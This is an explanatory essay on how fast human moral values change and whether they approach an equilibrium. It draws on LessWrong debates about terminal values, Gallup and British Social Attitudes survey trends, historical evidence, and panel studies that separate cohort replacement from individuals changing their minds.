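# Are human values changing quickly, and do they approach an equilibrium? Cultural moral change, slow genetic change and the problem of fixing a target

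## What is a value, and what would it mean for values to change or to settle?

Values are what people want, admire or believe is right. They guide what people choose and how they judge one another, and they differ between societies and generations. Sociologists track these differences with repeated surveys, while geneticists and evolutionary psychologists look for whatever underlies them and stays the same.

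How fast values change depends on whether we mean the judgements people pass on each other's conduct or the wants they are born with. The judgements are changing fast. American approval of same-sex marriage, for example, more than doubled between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. That is about one human generation, and the human genome hardly changes in that time, so the wants people are born with stay almost the same.

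Both answers appear in the comments on *Value evolution*, an essay Phil Goetz posted in the early 2010s on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. One reader remarked that human values "seem to be changing faster lately" and so did not appear to be approaching an equilibrium. Another held that what people ultimately want, such as warmth, sweet tastes and freedom from pain, evolves very slowly with the genome, while morality is partly cultural and changes much faster. The two readers use "values" to mean different things, so they do not contradict each other.

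### Ends and means

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, however they came to want it. An instrumental value is something a person wants because they believe it leads to something else they want. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. They want to give her penicillin, and they want her to live. English uses "want" for both, but they would stop wanting to give her penicillin as soon as they learned that it would kill her.

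Yudkowsky then puts the distinction into a small piece of decision theory. List the possible outcomes O and the possible actions A. A utility function U gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A conditional probability P(O | A) expresses how likely the person thinks each outcome is after each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes,

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

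and the person picks the action with the highest sum. Let U be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, and suppose that she has a 90% chance with penicillin and a 30% chance without. Penicillin scores 0.9 and doing without it scores 0.3, so the brother gives the injection. Now swap the two probabilities. The scores swap as well, and he keeps the needle away from her, though nothing in U has changed.

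Terminal values are part of the utility function U. Instrumental values depend on beliefs, and in this scheme they are only shortcuts for planning. If opening the car door reliably leads to driving to the shop, aiming to open the door saves thought. But nobody would tear the door off to get it open, because an open door is useful only as a step towards driving to the shop.

Values are hard to observe because a change of mind about facts can reverse what people say they want while their ends stay the same, and people cannot easily tell which of their wants are ends. Yudkowsky notes that "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel alike as moral beliefs, although the wish for a ban may rest on a forecast about crime. One opponent of the ban may value freedom as an end, and another as a means. He does not think that all moral disputes come down to facts, and cites female circumcision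 as a case where the ends themselves seem to differ. Asking people what they would want if the facts were different can help separate their ends from their means, but ordinary opinion polls seldom do this, and Yudkowsky warns that such questions also mislead.

### A shared meal

The terms "ends" and "means" describe what one person wants, but we need other terms for where those wants come from and how they show. In an invented example, somebody brings a large animal home to a camp of hunters.

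Nearly everyone in a hunter-gatherer camp gets angry at losing a fair share, feels for a hungry child, and learned early the adults' rule for dividing food. These responses come from evolved motivations, the drives, emotions and readinesses to learn that develop in nearly all humans because of their shared genome. The rule, for example that every household gets meat and the hunter does not choose the cuts, is part of the camp's cultural morality, the norms and moral judgements that people learn from others and pass on. People in a neighbouring camp may have the same emotions but let the hunter's family eat first.

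Suppose a visiting researcher asks a woman in the camp whether it is wrong to keep meat instead of sharing it, and she says yes. Her answer is a moral attitude, a person's stated judgement of a practice as a survey records it. The researcher still doesn't know her reasons. She may share because she expects meat in return in a bad week, which makes sharing an instrumental value for her. Or she may want everyone to eat, and would share even with a neighbour who was leaving for good. Then she holds everyone having enough to eat as a terminal value, even if she learned it from her grandmother.

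If the camp then gets freezers, meat keeps, a bad week is no longer dangerous, and sharing is no longer useful as insurance. Within twenty years the rule may lapse, and the number of people who tell the researcher that keeping meat back is wrong may fall by half. People are still just as capable of anger at unfair treatment, but they now direct it at other things, such as unpaid wages. Whether any terminal value has changed depends on why people shared, which the survey did not record. Those who shared for insurance have only changed their belief about whether sharing is useful. But if the woman cared for its own sake whether the neighbours ate, and her grandchildren no longer do, a terminal value has been lost.

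Readers of *Value evolution* disagreed over the same ambiguity in real cases. One argued that people in the past accepted slavery and cruel punishments because they saw no other way to feed everyone or keep order, and that abolition and penal reform came from better means to ends people already had. Another replied that many people today think punishment is right for its own sake, and would oppose making prisons less unpleasant even if doing so were shown to cut crime. Neither offered data, and counting approving answers would not have settled the disagreement.

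### Two meanings of "terminal value"

The reader who listed warmth and sweet tastes called them "terminal values", meaning wants that evolution built in. On this view, the Church has changed a childless Catholic priest's beliefs about the world but not what he ultimately wants. Wanting something for its own sake is a different notion, since a priest may want to serve God for its own sake without any gene specifying that want.

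Goetz takes an extreme version of the evolutionary meaning in *Uncategories and empty categories*. He writes that human behaviour carries out a utility function whose terminal values are all statements about allele frequencies (how common particular gene variants are). Until recently nobody knew that allele frequencies existed, so he concludes that nothing people think they value can be a terminal value of theirs. In his example, parents who accept a gay son and put his happiness above social pressure have overwritten terminal genetic values with instrumental human ones. In the everyday sense the labels would be reversed, because the parents want their son's happiness for its own sake.

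A commenter on the essay pointed out that no brain can observe reproductive fitness directly, so natural selection could only give people proxies that tended to correlate with it. Those proxies are therefore the terminal values humans actually have. Goetz answered that genetic values should be called terminal because they serve no further goal and so do not change, whereas human preferences shift with the environment. But Goetz's answer describes a process of selection, which does not want anything.

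*Thou Art Godshatter*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, helps explain why people ended up with stand-ins for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly a creature's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Fitness is a subtle idea. It depends on shared variation within a breeding population, so a sister counts as one-half related, while the 95% of genes that people share with chimpanzees don't count at all. Biologists have begun to understand the full range of causes of reproductive success only in the last century, and an intelligent creature that aimed at fitness without their knowledge would fail badly. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly contrasts the short description of what evolution selects for with people's "big mess of opaque habits and desires". He also predicts, and finds it disturbing, that with enough further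 evolution, descendants may come to know plainly that they just want more descendants. In such creatures the two meanings of "terminal value" would coincide, as they do not in people now.

The evolutionary usage has academic defenders too. The doctoral thesis *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* treats the fitness benefits of an organism's circumstances and activities as, in effect, what has intrinsic value for it. Kin selection, which favours help to relatives, and reciprocal altruism, in which help is returned, extend this value to others, and in humans cultural selection extends it, in a certain respect, to everyone. This is a theory of what is good for an organism, and one can accept it without supposing that the organism wants those things.

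How fast terminal values can change depends partly on what the term means. If terminal values are by definition whatever the genome builds in, they can change only as fast as the genome does, and no survey could show otherwise. If they are what people want for its own sake, how fast they change is an empirical question. It is clearer to use "terminal value" for what people want for its own sake and "evolved motivation" for what they inherit. Some motivations are both, such as the wish to be free of pain, but the two can also differ. A man may have a built-in craving for sugar that he would gladly lose, and a woman may want a dying language to survive although it brings her nothing else. It is harder to say whether learned wants like hers are really ends or disguised means to some inherited satisfaction, and definitions will not settle that dispute.

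### What settling would mean

Values are in equilibrium if they would return to their current state after a small disturbance, as long as conditions stay the same. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "settled", which only means that a value has stopped changing.

A toy model shows how much the definition demands. Let x be the share of a population that approves of some practice. Each year a fraction a of those who disapprove come round to it, and a fraction b of those who approve turn against it, so that

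x(next year) = x + a(1 − x) − bx.

The share stops moving when the two flows match, at x* = a/(a + b). With a at 3% and b at 1%, that is 75%. If a scandal lowers approval to 65%, the gap from 75% shrinks by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years. If conditions change and a drops to 1%, the equilibrium falls to 50%, and an observer would record decades of movement even though the process had an equilibrium the whole time.

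A plateau is a period in which the line is flat. If a and b are zero, approval stays where it is, but it also stays at 65% after the scandal because nothing pulls it back. Two opposed trends can also cancel each other out for ten years and then stop doing so. So a run of identical survey results does not establish an equilibrium. To establish one, researchers have to watch the process recover from a shock, or understand the forces well enough to say that it would.

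Equilibrium does not require agreement either. At the 75% resting point, a quarter of the population disapproves indefinitely, though individuals keep changing sides in both directions. A whole society can also agree on something in one decade and abandon it in the next.

The philosopher John Rawls used "equilibrium" in another sense. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he described a person who goes back and forth between general principles and considered judgements about particular cases, revising both until they fit. He called the result reflective equilibrium. It concerns how one person's convictions fit together, not where a population's values are heading. A society's morality could stay the same for centuries despite being full of contradictions, and one careful thinker could reach reflective equilibrium while everyone nearby was changing their mind. Rawls did not claim that the fit would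 last, since further reflection might upset it.

### How the question arose

*Value evolution* responded to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The speed of value change matters in practice for AI because, if designers fix a system's target once, based on the values of one period, the system may still pursue that target after people's values have changed.

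Goetz argued against the view that reflection improves morality and thereby brings it closer to equilibrium. He argued that no evidence could show improvement, because a society that judged its ancestors' values superior would already have adopted them. He attributed the great moral changes to economic advantage rather than reflection. Because cultural change had tended to accelerate, he thought values were moving away from equilibrium, though he allowed that the trend might have reversed in the last several decades.

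The essay is a clear and useful early statement that human values are neither constant nor settled, but its supporting arguments are less convincing. A reader pointed out that its argument about evidence would apply equally to factual knowledge, since no society could go on believing that its ancestors' factual opinions were better than its own, yet few would conclude that nobody can have evidence of growing knowledge. The historical argument is weaker still. Goetz attributed the North's lack of interest in slavery to a short growing season, but another reader replied that Chile declared in 1811 that no more children would be born slaves, Britain abolished slavery across its empire in 1833, and most of the tropical colonies of the New World had abolished it before the United States did in 1865. Goetz's suggestion that moral change may be "value-neutral drift" also doesn't fit his economic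 account. Value drift is change that nothing steers towards what is true, useful or endorsed on reflection, but if values follow the interests of the powerful, they are being steered towards what is useful to the powerful.

Goetz shifts from Rawls's sense of equilibrium to the dynamic one. He calls the virtues of the *Iliad* close to a reflective equilibrium and blames Christianity, with its command to love one's enemies, for moving Western ethics far from it. A reader objected that reflective equilibrium requires people to test their views against rival moral outlooks, and that no one in the *Iliad* does this. Replying to another critic, Goetz gave a more modest version of his claim, that moral change has no bias towards equilibrium.

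He also wrote that values converge in the way evolution does, which is "Not at all". This claim also drew a good objection, which is that evolution converges readily. Programmers who use evolutionary algorithms have to work to stop them converging too early. In nature, changing environments are the main thing that prevents convergence, followed by runaway selection, in which a preference and the trait it favours reinforce each other. The same may be true of morality. Values might have no equilibrium, or they might have one that shifts whenever technology and ways of living change. A record of accelerating change is compatible with both.

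## How fast have moral attitudes moved in living memory and over the past few centuries?

Testing whether moral change is speeding up requires measurements from more than one period, and regular surveys of moral attitudes go back only a few decades. They show attitudes changing quickly on a few questions and slowly on many others. Since about 2022, some of the quick changes have partly reversed.

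### Same-sex marriage in American polls

American opinion on same-sex marriage is the usual example of fast change. Since 1996 the polling company Gallup has asked whether the law should recognise such marriages as valid, "with the same rights as traditional marriages". In March 1996, 27% said it should. Support reached 71% in May 2022 and again in 2023, then slipped to 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

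Support rose 44 points in 26 years, about 1.7 points a year, then fell 6 points in three years, or 2 points a year. It grew by 13 points between 1996 and 2009 and by 31 points between 2009 and 2022, more than twice as fast.

The fall is harder to measure than the rise because it is small compared with the error in each poll. Gallup's 2026 telephone poll of 1,001 randomly selected adults has a margin of error of ±4 points at the 95% confidence level. The difference between two such polls has a margin of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The drop from 68% to 65% in the last year could easily be chance, and the drop from 71% only just exceeds the margin. The 71% was also the highest reading in the series, so it was probably partly luck. Averaging the polls in threes gives 70.7% for 2021 to 2023 and 67.3% for 2024 to 2026, a fall of 3.3 points with a margin of about 3.3 points. Support has probably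 declined, but how fast is very uncertain.

In Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support among Republicans falls from 55% in 2022 to 37%, while support among Democrats stays at 87%. This difference between the parties makes it less likely that the overall decline is due to chance alone.

The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled, and the wording and order of questions can matter as much. Gallup's early polls referred to "homosexuals" instead of "same-sex couples". In May 2006 Gallup tried each wording on half its sample and got 39% and 42% in favour, a difference well within the margin of error. Question order may have a larger effect. In May 2004, 42% were in favour when the marriage question followed others about gay rights, but only 32% were in July, when those earlier questions were left out. Opinion may have shifted a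 little between the two polls, but at the average rate of change a 10-point shift would take six years. These effects are far too small to explain the long rise in support, though they make the exact level in any one year less certain.

Gallup also interviews different people each year, so its polls can show that the national average moved, but not whether individuals changed their minds or people with different views replaced them.

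### The rest of Gallup's list

Since 2001 Gallup has also asked U.S. adults whether each behaviour on a list, now 20 items long, is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. Approval of gay or lesbian relations made one of the largest gains. The table compares it with four other items. Figures up to 2025 come from Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, those for 2026 from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, and the 2006 peak for the death penalty from the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026).

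| Share calling it morally acceptable | First reading | Highest reading | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 64% | 62% |
| Sex between teenagers | 32% (2013) | 46% (2022) | 41% | 35% |
| Gambling | 63% (2001) | 71% (2020, 2022) | 63% | 57% |
| The death penalty | 63% (2001) | 71% (2006) | 56% | 52% |
| Changing one's gender | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 40% | 38% |

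Some moral judgements have hardly changed. In 2001, 7% of Americans called extramarital affairs acceptable, and in 2025, 8% did. The figures for human cloning were the same. Acceptance of polygamy, however, rose from 7% to 21% over the same period. Americans relaxed some of their other views on sex and marriage while continuing to disapprove of affairs almost as widely as before.

Acceptance of six behaviours hit record lows in 2026. It fell to 83% for birth control, 57% for gambling, 52% for the death penalty, 38% for changing one's gender and 27% for cloning animals. Acceptance of medical testing on animals was 45%, according to The Washington Times (2026), down from almost two-thirds in 2001. These lows do not reflect a general conservative turn, since acceptance of animal testing has been falling for a quarter of a century and doubts about the death penalty are more common among Democrats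 than among Republicans. Acceptance of birth control and gambling had been fairly steady for years before it fell.

Five items fell by between 6 and 9 points in a single year, including birth control, which had stood at 90% in 2025. Sampling error could explain some of these drops. Gallup put each moral question to only about 750 people in 2026, with a margin of 5 points, while the results from Gallup (2025) don't mention asking fewer than that year's full sample of 1,003. A one-year change on an item near 50% therefore has a margin of about 6.4 points. With 20 items, one would on average cross the 95% threshold each year even if no opinions changed. Because largely the same people answered all the questions, a slightly unusual sample could also push several items down together.

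The drop on birth control is harder to attribute to chance, because sampling error shrinks as a percentage approaches 0 or 100. It is unclear whether the drop will last. Frank Newport of Gallup wrote of the 2025 figures that some dips in opinion are temporary while others begin a longer trend, and he recommended waiting for more data. The 2026 poll adds to the evidence that the permissive trend has stopped, at least for now, but acceptance of most of these behaviours is still higher than it was 25 years ago.

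### Britain since 1983

The British Social Attitudes survey, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) has run since 1983, offers a longer record of some of the same questions. *A liberalisation in attitudes?* (Clery, 2023) reports that 17% of people in 1983 thought sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all", compared with 67% in 2022. From its low of 11% in 1987, the share rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year, almost the same pace as American support for same-sex marriage.

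The fall from 17% to 11% is useful for judging the American reversal. It coincided with the AIDS epidemic and came shortly before Section 28, a 1988 law that forbade local councils to promote homosexuality. Approval did not pass its 1983 level again until 1993. The liberal trend was not over, although an observer in 1987 might reasonably have concluded that it was. The American decline may not reverse as well, but three or four years of falling figures are too few to tell a setback from a turning point.

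Approval in Britain later jumped from 47% to 57% between 2012 and 2013, around the time Parliament legalised same-sex marriage, and has shown no clear trend since 2017. Answers to other questions changed at very different speeds. Over the four decades, the share who thought premarital sex not wrong at all rose from 42% to 78%, and support for allowing an abortion when the woman simply does not want the child rose from 37% to 76%. British views on extramarital sex have been as steady as American ones, with 58% thinking it always wrong in 1983 and 57% in 2022.

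The fastest change in Clery's chapter was in the opposite direction. In 2019, 53% thought people should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate, and in 2022 only 30% did, a fall of nearly 8 points a year. Part of that fall may come from the survey's switch from face-to-face interviews to online questionnaires in 2020, because people may be more willing to admit disapproval online than to an interviewer.

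NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43* gives newer figures, from autumn 2025. Support for letting a doctor end the life of a terminally ill patient who asks for it was 79%, compared with 80% in 1995. For patients with a painful, incurable illness that will not kill them, support rose from 41% to 62% over the same 30 years, or 0.7 percentage points a year. Attitudes can therefore change at quite different rates on two versions of one moral question. Only 11.6% of the individuals NatCen selected took part, so modern surveys, too, depend on the people who answer resembling those who don't.

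### Before there were polls

Historians have no random-sample opinion surveys from the 18th century or other periods before modern polling. They have to infer people's values from laws, behaviour and written words, none of which measures values directly.

Slavery is the most famous case, and the dates given here are for changes in law. Vermont's constitution banned adult slavery in 1777. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and passed an abolition act in 1833, but most of the people the act freed had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. Slavery had been legal throughout the Americas before Vermont's ban, so ending its legality there took 111 years. The change was not steady, since France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished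 it again in 1848.

There is some evidence that opinion moved too, at least in Britain. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and well over a million signed petitions against slavery in 1833. But the population had grown, campaigners had become better organised, and women signed in large numbers only in the later campaign. We cannot tell from the signatures what share of the public objected to slavery in either year.

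Laws can change long before public opinion does, or long after. NatCen notes that Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder in 1965 and legalised sex between men in 1967, although the public seemed to oppose both reforms. In 1983, half of the people in Clery's data still said same-sex relations were always wrong. By contrast, about four in five people supported assisted dying for three decades while the law forbade it. A historian who relied only on statutes would date the change in British attitudes to homosexuality far too early and miss the support for assisted dying. Law is not a reliable guide to behaviour either. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that nearly 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021, long after almost every country had banned slavery.

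Homicide rates measure behaviour rather than attitudes, but they go back much further than opinion surveys. Manuel Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003) collects estimates from coroners' rolls, court records and modern statistics. The estimates for England fall from about 23 killings a year per 100,000 people in the 13th and 14th centuries to 7 in the 16th, 5 in the 17th, 1.5 in the 18th and around 1 in the late 20th. The rate fell by more than nine-tenths, mostly before 1800.

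The fall in killing may partly reflect a growing respect for life, but stronger courts, fewer men carrying weapons and new ways of settling quarrels could all have reduced it without anyone valuing life more. Better medicine also contributed, because a stab wound that killed in 1300 often would not kill today. The oldest figures are rough, since they come from the few places whose records survive, and historians have to estimate how many people lived there.

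Printed words are closer evidence of what people thought, or at least of what authors wrote about. *Twentieth Century Morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) charts the frequency of 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. General terms such as "good" and "evil" became much rarer until about 1980, then recovered sharply. Words about harm rose steeply after 1980, while words about fairness had no consistent trend. These frequencies measure how much authors discussed a subject, not which side they took, since a book defending cruelty and a book condemning it both add to the count for "cruelty". The series is still useful here because it shows turning points rather than a single direction or a steadily rising speed.

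### Is moral change speeding up?

People's impressions are a poor guide to how fast moral attitudes change. In Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low*, 80% of Americans say in 2026 that the country's moral values are getting worse, up 14 points from a year earlier. Among Republicans, the figure was 97% in 2023, 39% in 2025 after Donald Trump returned to office, and 67% in 2026. No moral attitude on Gallup's list changed nearly as much in those years. The answers seem to depend more on who is in power than on any change in morals.

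Change has accelerated within some individual series. American support for same-sex marriage, for example, grew faster after 2009. Some of that is expected, because opinions that spread from a minority to a majority often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest near 50% and slow again towards the end. In one simple version, the odds of approval, the ratio of supporters to everyone else, grow by the same factor in each equal period. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 40% in 2009, which multiplied the odds by 1.8. Multiplying them by 1.8 again would have brought support to about 55% in 2022, but the actual figure was 71%, so growth sped up by more than the curve alone would predict. Support then stopped rising. Acceleration partway through one change is weak evidence that morality as a whole is changing faster.

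A bigger problem is that people tend to choose examples of moral change where opinion moved far. They discuss same-sex marriage for this reason and rarely mention extramarital affairs, where opinion has moved much less. Estimates of the speed of moral change based on the famous cases will therefore be too high.

A broader set of questions gives a better idea of the typical speed of change. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Householders*, took 43 attitudes from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and compared people interviewed in 1972 to 1976 with people interviewed in 2006 to 2008. For each attitude, he calculated how strongly the liberal answer was associated with being in the later group. The only change he classed as strong was in white Americans' support for laws against racial discrimination in selling homes, which rose from 32% to 74%.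 Eight attitudes changed moderately, nine changed a little, 16 changed by an amount Davis calls trivial, and nine hardly changed.

The median item is in the trivial group, which in Davis's data usually means a shift of 5 to 10 points over about 33 years, or 0.15 to 0.3 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose roughly six to eleven times as fast. Some items moved in the conservative direction. The share who thought extramarital sex was not always wrong fell from 27% to 18%, and acceptance of abortion when the fetus has a serious defect fell from 82% to 74%.

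Davis's list has its own biases. Eleven of the 43 items concern politics, such as how much the government should spend, and those changed less than the questions about sex and free speech. The survey had also stopped asking some questions as agreement approached its ceiling. For example, approval of women going out to work rose from 65% to 83% between 1972 and 1988, but the survey then dropped the question, so the comparison omits an attitude that changed quickly. Correcting for this would raise the typical speed somewhat, though probably nowhere near the speed at which attitudes to same-sex marriage changed.

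Davis also expected a slowdown. He argued that rising education and more liberal upbringings had driven much of the change, that both had levelled off for Americans born after about 1950, and that the resulting gains would run out around 2023. Gallup's peaks in 2022 and 2023 fit this closely. But Davis predicted that the gap between old and young would close by then, and on same-sex marriage it has not. In 2026, 78% of Americans under 35 supported same-sex marriage, against 52% of those aged 55 and over. One wide gap does not refute his forecast, which covered the average of many attitudes, but the timing of the peak may be partly coincidence.

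Comparisons with the distant past are also difficult because short intervals can make change look fast. Gallup's marriage figure jumped from 44% to 53% between May 2010 and May 2011, then fell back to 48% by December 2011. The 9-point rise in that first year was five times the long-run average rate. Medieval homicide figures each cover a century or more, so they average out any sudden rises and falls. Comparing them with yearly modern data will make change seem to accelerate even if the underlying process never changed.

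Detailed older records, where they exist, show that very fast moral change is not new. For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet to keep them small. *The Disappearance of Foot-Binding in Tinghsien* (Sidney Gamble, 1943) reports a survey of a rural county south of Beijing. About 99% of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, but there were no new cases among girls born after 1919. A nearly universal custom disappeared there in about 30 years of births, faster than Americans came to accept same-sex marriage. The survey measured behaviour rather than opinion, and foot-binding, too, is a case people remember because it changed. It shows that change this fast was possible a century ago, but not how common it was. To show that moral change has accelerated in general, researchers would need a record of attitudes from the 18th or 19th century as broad as Davis's,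 and none exists.

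## Do people change their moral views, or are they replaced by people with other views?

Sociologists call everyone born in the same years a cohort. Approval of a practice can rise through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with other views become adults, or through within-cohort change, in which a cohort's average view shifts. People across a country can change their minds within a few years, but replacing all its adults takes about 60, so the speed of moral change depends on which process is causing it.

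### Asking the same people again

To find out whether individuals change their minds, researchers have to run a panel study, in which they interview the same people several times. Even then, a new answer does not prove a new view. People misread questions, or answer under the influence of that morning's news. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two simple models of how someone answers the same question again and again:

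Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Active updating: y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

Here y(t) is the answer at interview t, v(t) is whatever is new or accidental on that occasion, and U is a fixed tendency the person formed before the study began. People with settled dispositions may stray from U for a while, but they return to it. People who actively update start from their previous answer, so each change carries into their later answers.

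Suppose a man rates, from 1 to 5, how far he agrees that a working mother can be as close to her children as a mother who stays at home. He answers 2 in 2008 and 4 in 2010. If his disposition is settled, the two answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess for 2012 is their average, 3. If he updates, the best guess is 4, and his 2008 answer no longer matters. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation for the third answer:

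E(y3) = α + φβy2 + (1 − φ)βy1

The number β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and it is 0 if people answer at random. The number φ divides the weight between the two earlier answers. If φ is near 0.5, both count about equally, which points to a stable baseline. If it is near 1, almost only the more recent answer counts, which points to lasting change. The constant α captures any shift that everyone shares.

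They applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, whose staff interviewed three groups of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. They found no sign of updating on 75 of the questions, about 40%.

One question was whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all the switches were temporary or mistaken, about half of these people, 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That is slightly too low, because some of the people who really changed their minds are among the expected 129. If everyone with a new view repeated it and half of the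 others did so by chance, only 37 people, or 1.6%, changed their minds in two years.

Gay rights were an exception, with signs of updating on all six questions. On most of the questions where people updated at all, Kiley and Vaisey found no consistent difference between younger and older adults. On a few questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed signs of updating. On some, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people updated more.

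The test is biased towards settled dispositions, because errors in answering look just like temporary changes and pull φ towards 0.5, which can hide some real updating. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore used another method on the same 183 questions. They fitted versions of both models to all three answers, instead of only predicting the last one, and treated each group of interviewees separately, for a total of 536 three-wave panels. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, while neither was clearly better in the rest. Updating fitted better in every group for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars, not moral attitudes.

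But each panel lasted only about four years. Vaisey and Kiley note that a settled view can still change for good when circumstances change, especially after major public events. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) uses six longer panels from five countries and finds that people do change persistently over their lives, though by little compared with the stable differences between them. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, 2023) puts Lersch's average change at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this would be about 3.5 points a decade if everyone moved in the same direction.

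Edelmann and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in people's answers, excluding random fluctuation, came from individuals changing during the panel. The median share across 609 items was 9%. Some adults changed their views, but most of the disagreement among them predated the interviews.

### Fifty years instead of four

Over a longer period, however, views changed within cohorts as well as between them. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analysed 283 variables from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018. He counted an answer as liberal if people who called themselves liberal were more likely to give it. Within cohorts, answers became more liberal over time on 51% of the opinion questions and more conservative on 11%. The remaining questions either had no political slant or showed no trend. The most recent cohorts were more liberal than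 the earliest on 62% of the opinion questions and more conservative on 5%.

The length of the record largely explains how the average view within cohorts could move on most questions even if most adults have settled views. The median attitude in Davis's study moved by 0.15 to 0.3 points a year. At 0.2 points a year, an average moves by less than one point during a four-year panel, which is hard to tell from noise, but by about nine points between 1972 and 2018. Hout's percentages also count only the direction of change, so a small drift adds as much to the 51% as a large swing.

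The panel tests can also miss a change that everyone shares. If every person's approval rises by the same amount between interviews, α absorbs the rise and φ stays at 0.5. One version of the settled model in the 2021 study also allows the average to move. A result in favour of settled dispositions therefore means that people mostly kept their places relative to one another, though the whole population may have moved. In practice the average seldom moved far in four years, since a model with no change in the average fitted 83% of the panels acceptably.

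Average views within Hout's cohorts could also change because some members die earlier than others, but this is unlikely to explain the largest shifts. The share of people who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" rose by 30 points within cohorts between 1990 and 2018, or 1.1 points a year.

American attitudes to sex before marriage became more liberal almost entirely through replacement. In the early 1970s, 62% of people born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51% of those born around 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Hout found no significant change within cohorts after that. People kept the view they had formed when young, and the average moved as the oldest died and were replaced by cohorts who agreed with the baby boomers.

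### How fast can replacement move an average?

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on what replacement can do. Assume that adult life lasts 60 years, that all cohorts are the same size and that nobody changes their mind. Each year one sixtieth of the adults die and the same number of young people take their place, so

yearly change = (approval among those entering − approval among those leaving) / 60.

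Many Americans must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage, because support rose by 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2022, too fast for replacement alone to explain. If 75% of new adults approve of something and only 25% of the people who died did, replacement raises average approval by about 0.8 points a year, half that rate. Even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died had opposed it, replacement would have added just under 1.7 points a year. That limit is approximate because cohorts differ in size, but the actual gap in support was far smaller than 100 points.

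Other sources also report change within generations. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, found that American opinion began to turn in favour of gay rights in 1992 in all birth cohorts. According to The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes*, support for same-sex marriage rose at roughly the same rate in each generation, though it started lower among older people. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, describe change within cohorts as a much more important cause of growing acceptance than cohort replacement.

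The formula also helps with a case where the panel and long-run evidence seem to conflict. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on the legalisation of marijuana and concluded that replacement had been the main cause of recent change. But Hout reports that support rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, or 1.6 points a year. For replacement alone to produce that rise, support would have to be 97 points higher among new adults than among the people dying. The real gap was much smaller, because Americans born after the 1950s hardly differ on this question from those born in 1954. Over those three decades, at least, most of the rise must have happened within cohorts. Kiley and Vaisey studied a shorter period, but their test would also have missed a shift shared by people of all ages.

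However, replacement is fast enough to explain ordinary moral change. For the median attitude in Davis's study, a gap of 9 to 18 points between new adults and the people dying would account for the change even if nobody changed their mind.

If generations hold the same views, replacing older people with younger ones does not change average opinion. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, an analysis of General Social Survey answers up to 2022, reports minimal differences between generations and larger ones between survey years. Support fell in the 1980s, recovered in the 1990s, fell again and has since drifted upwards. Rosenfeld's figures show little net change. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should have access to a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did.

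### When the two processes pull in opposite directions

Replacement and within-cohort change can also have opposite effects. *Sexual morality*, an online analysis of the General Social Survey, shows that opposition to same-sex relations hardly changed between 1972 and 1990. But Hout found that people within cohorts were becoming more disapproving in those years, while younger cohorts were more accepting than older ones. These two effects roughly cancelled out. In the early 1990s, people within cohorts started to become more accepting, so both processes increased acceptance and it rose quickly.

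Something similar to the 1980s may be happening now. This table gives Gallup's results by age from May 2026.

| Share of U.S. adults | 18 to 34 | 35 to 54 | 55 and over | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The law should recognise same-sex marriages | 78% | 70% | 52% | 65% |
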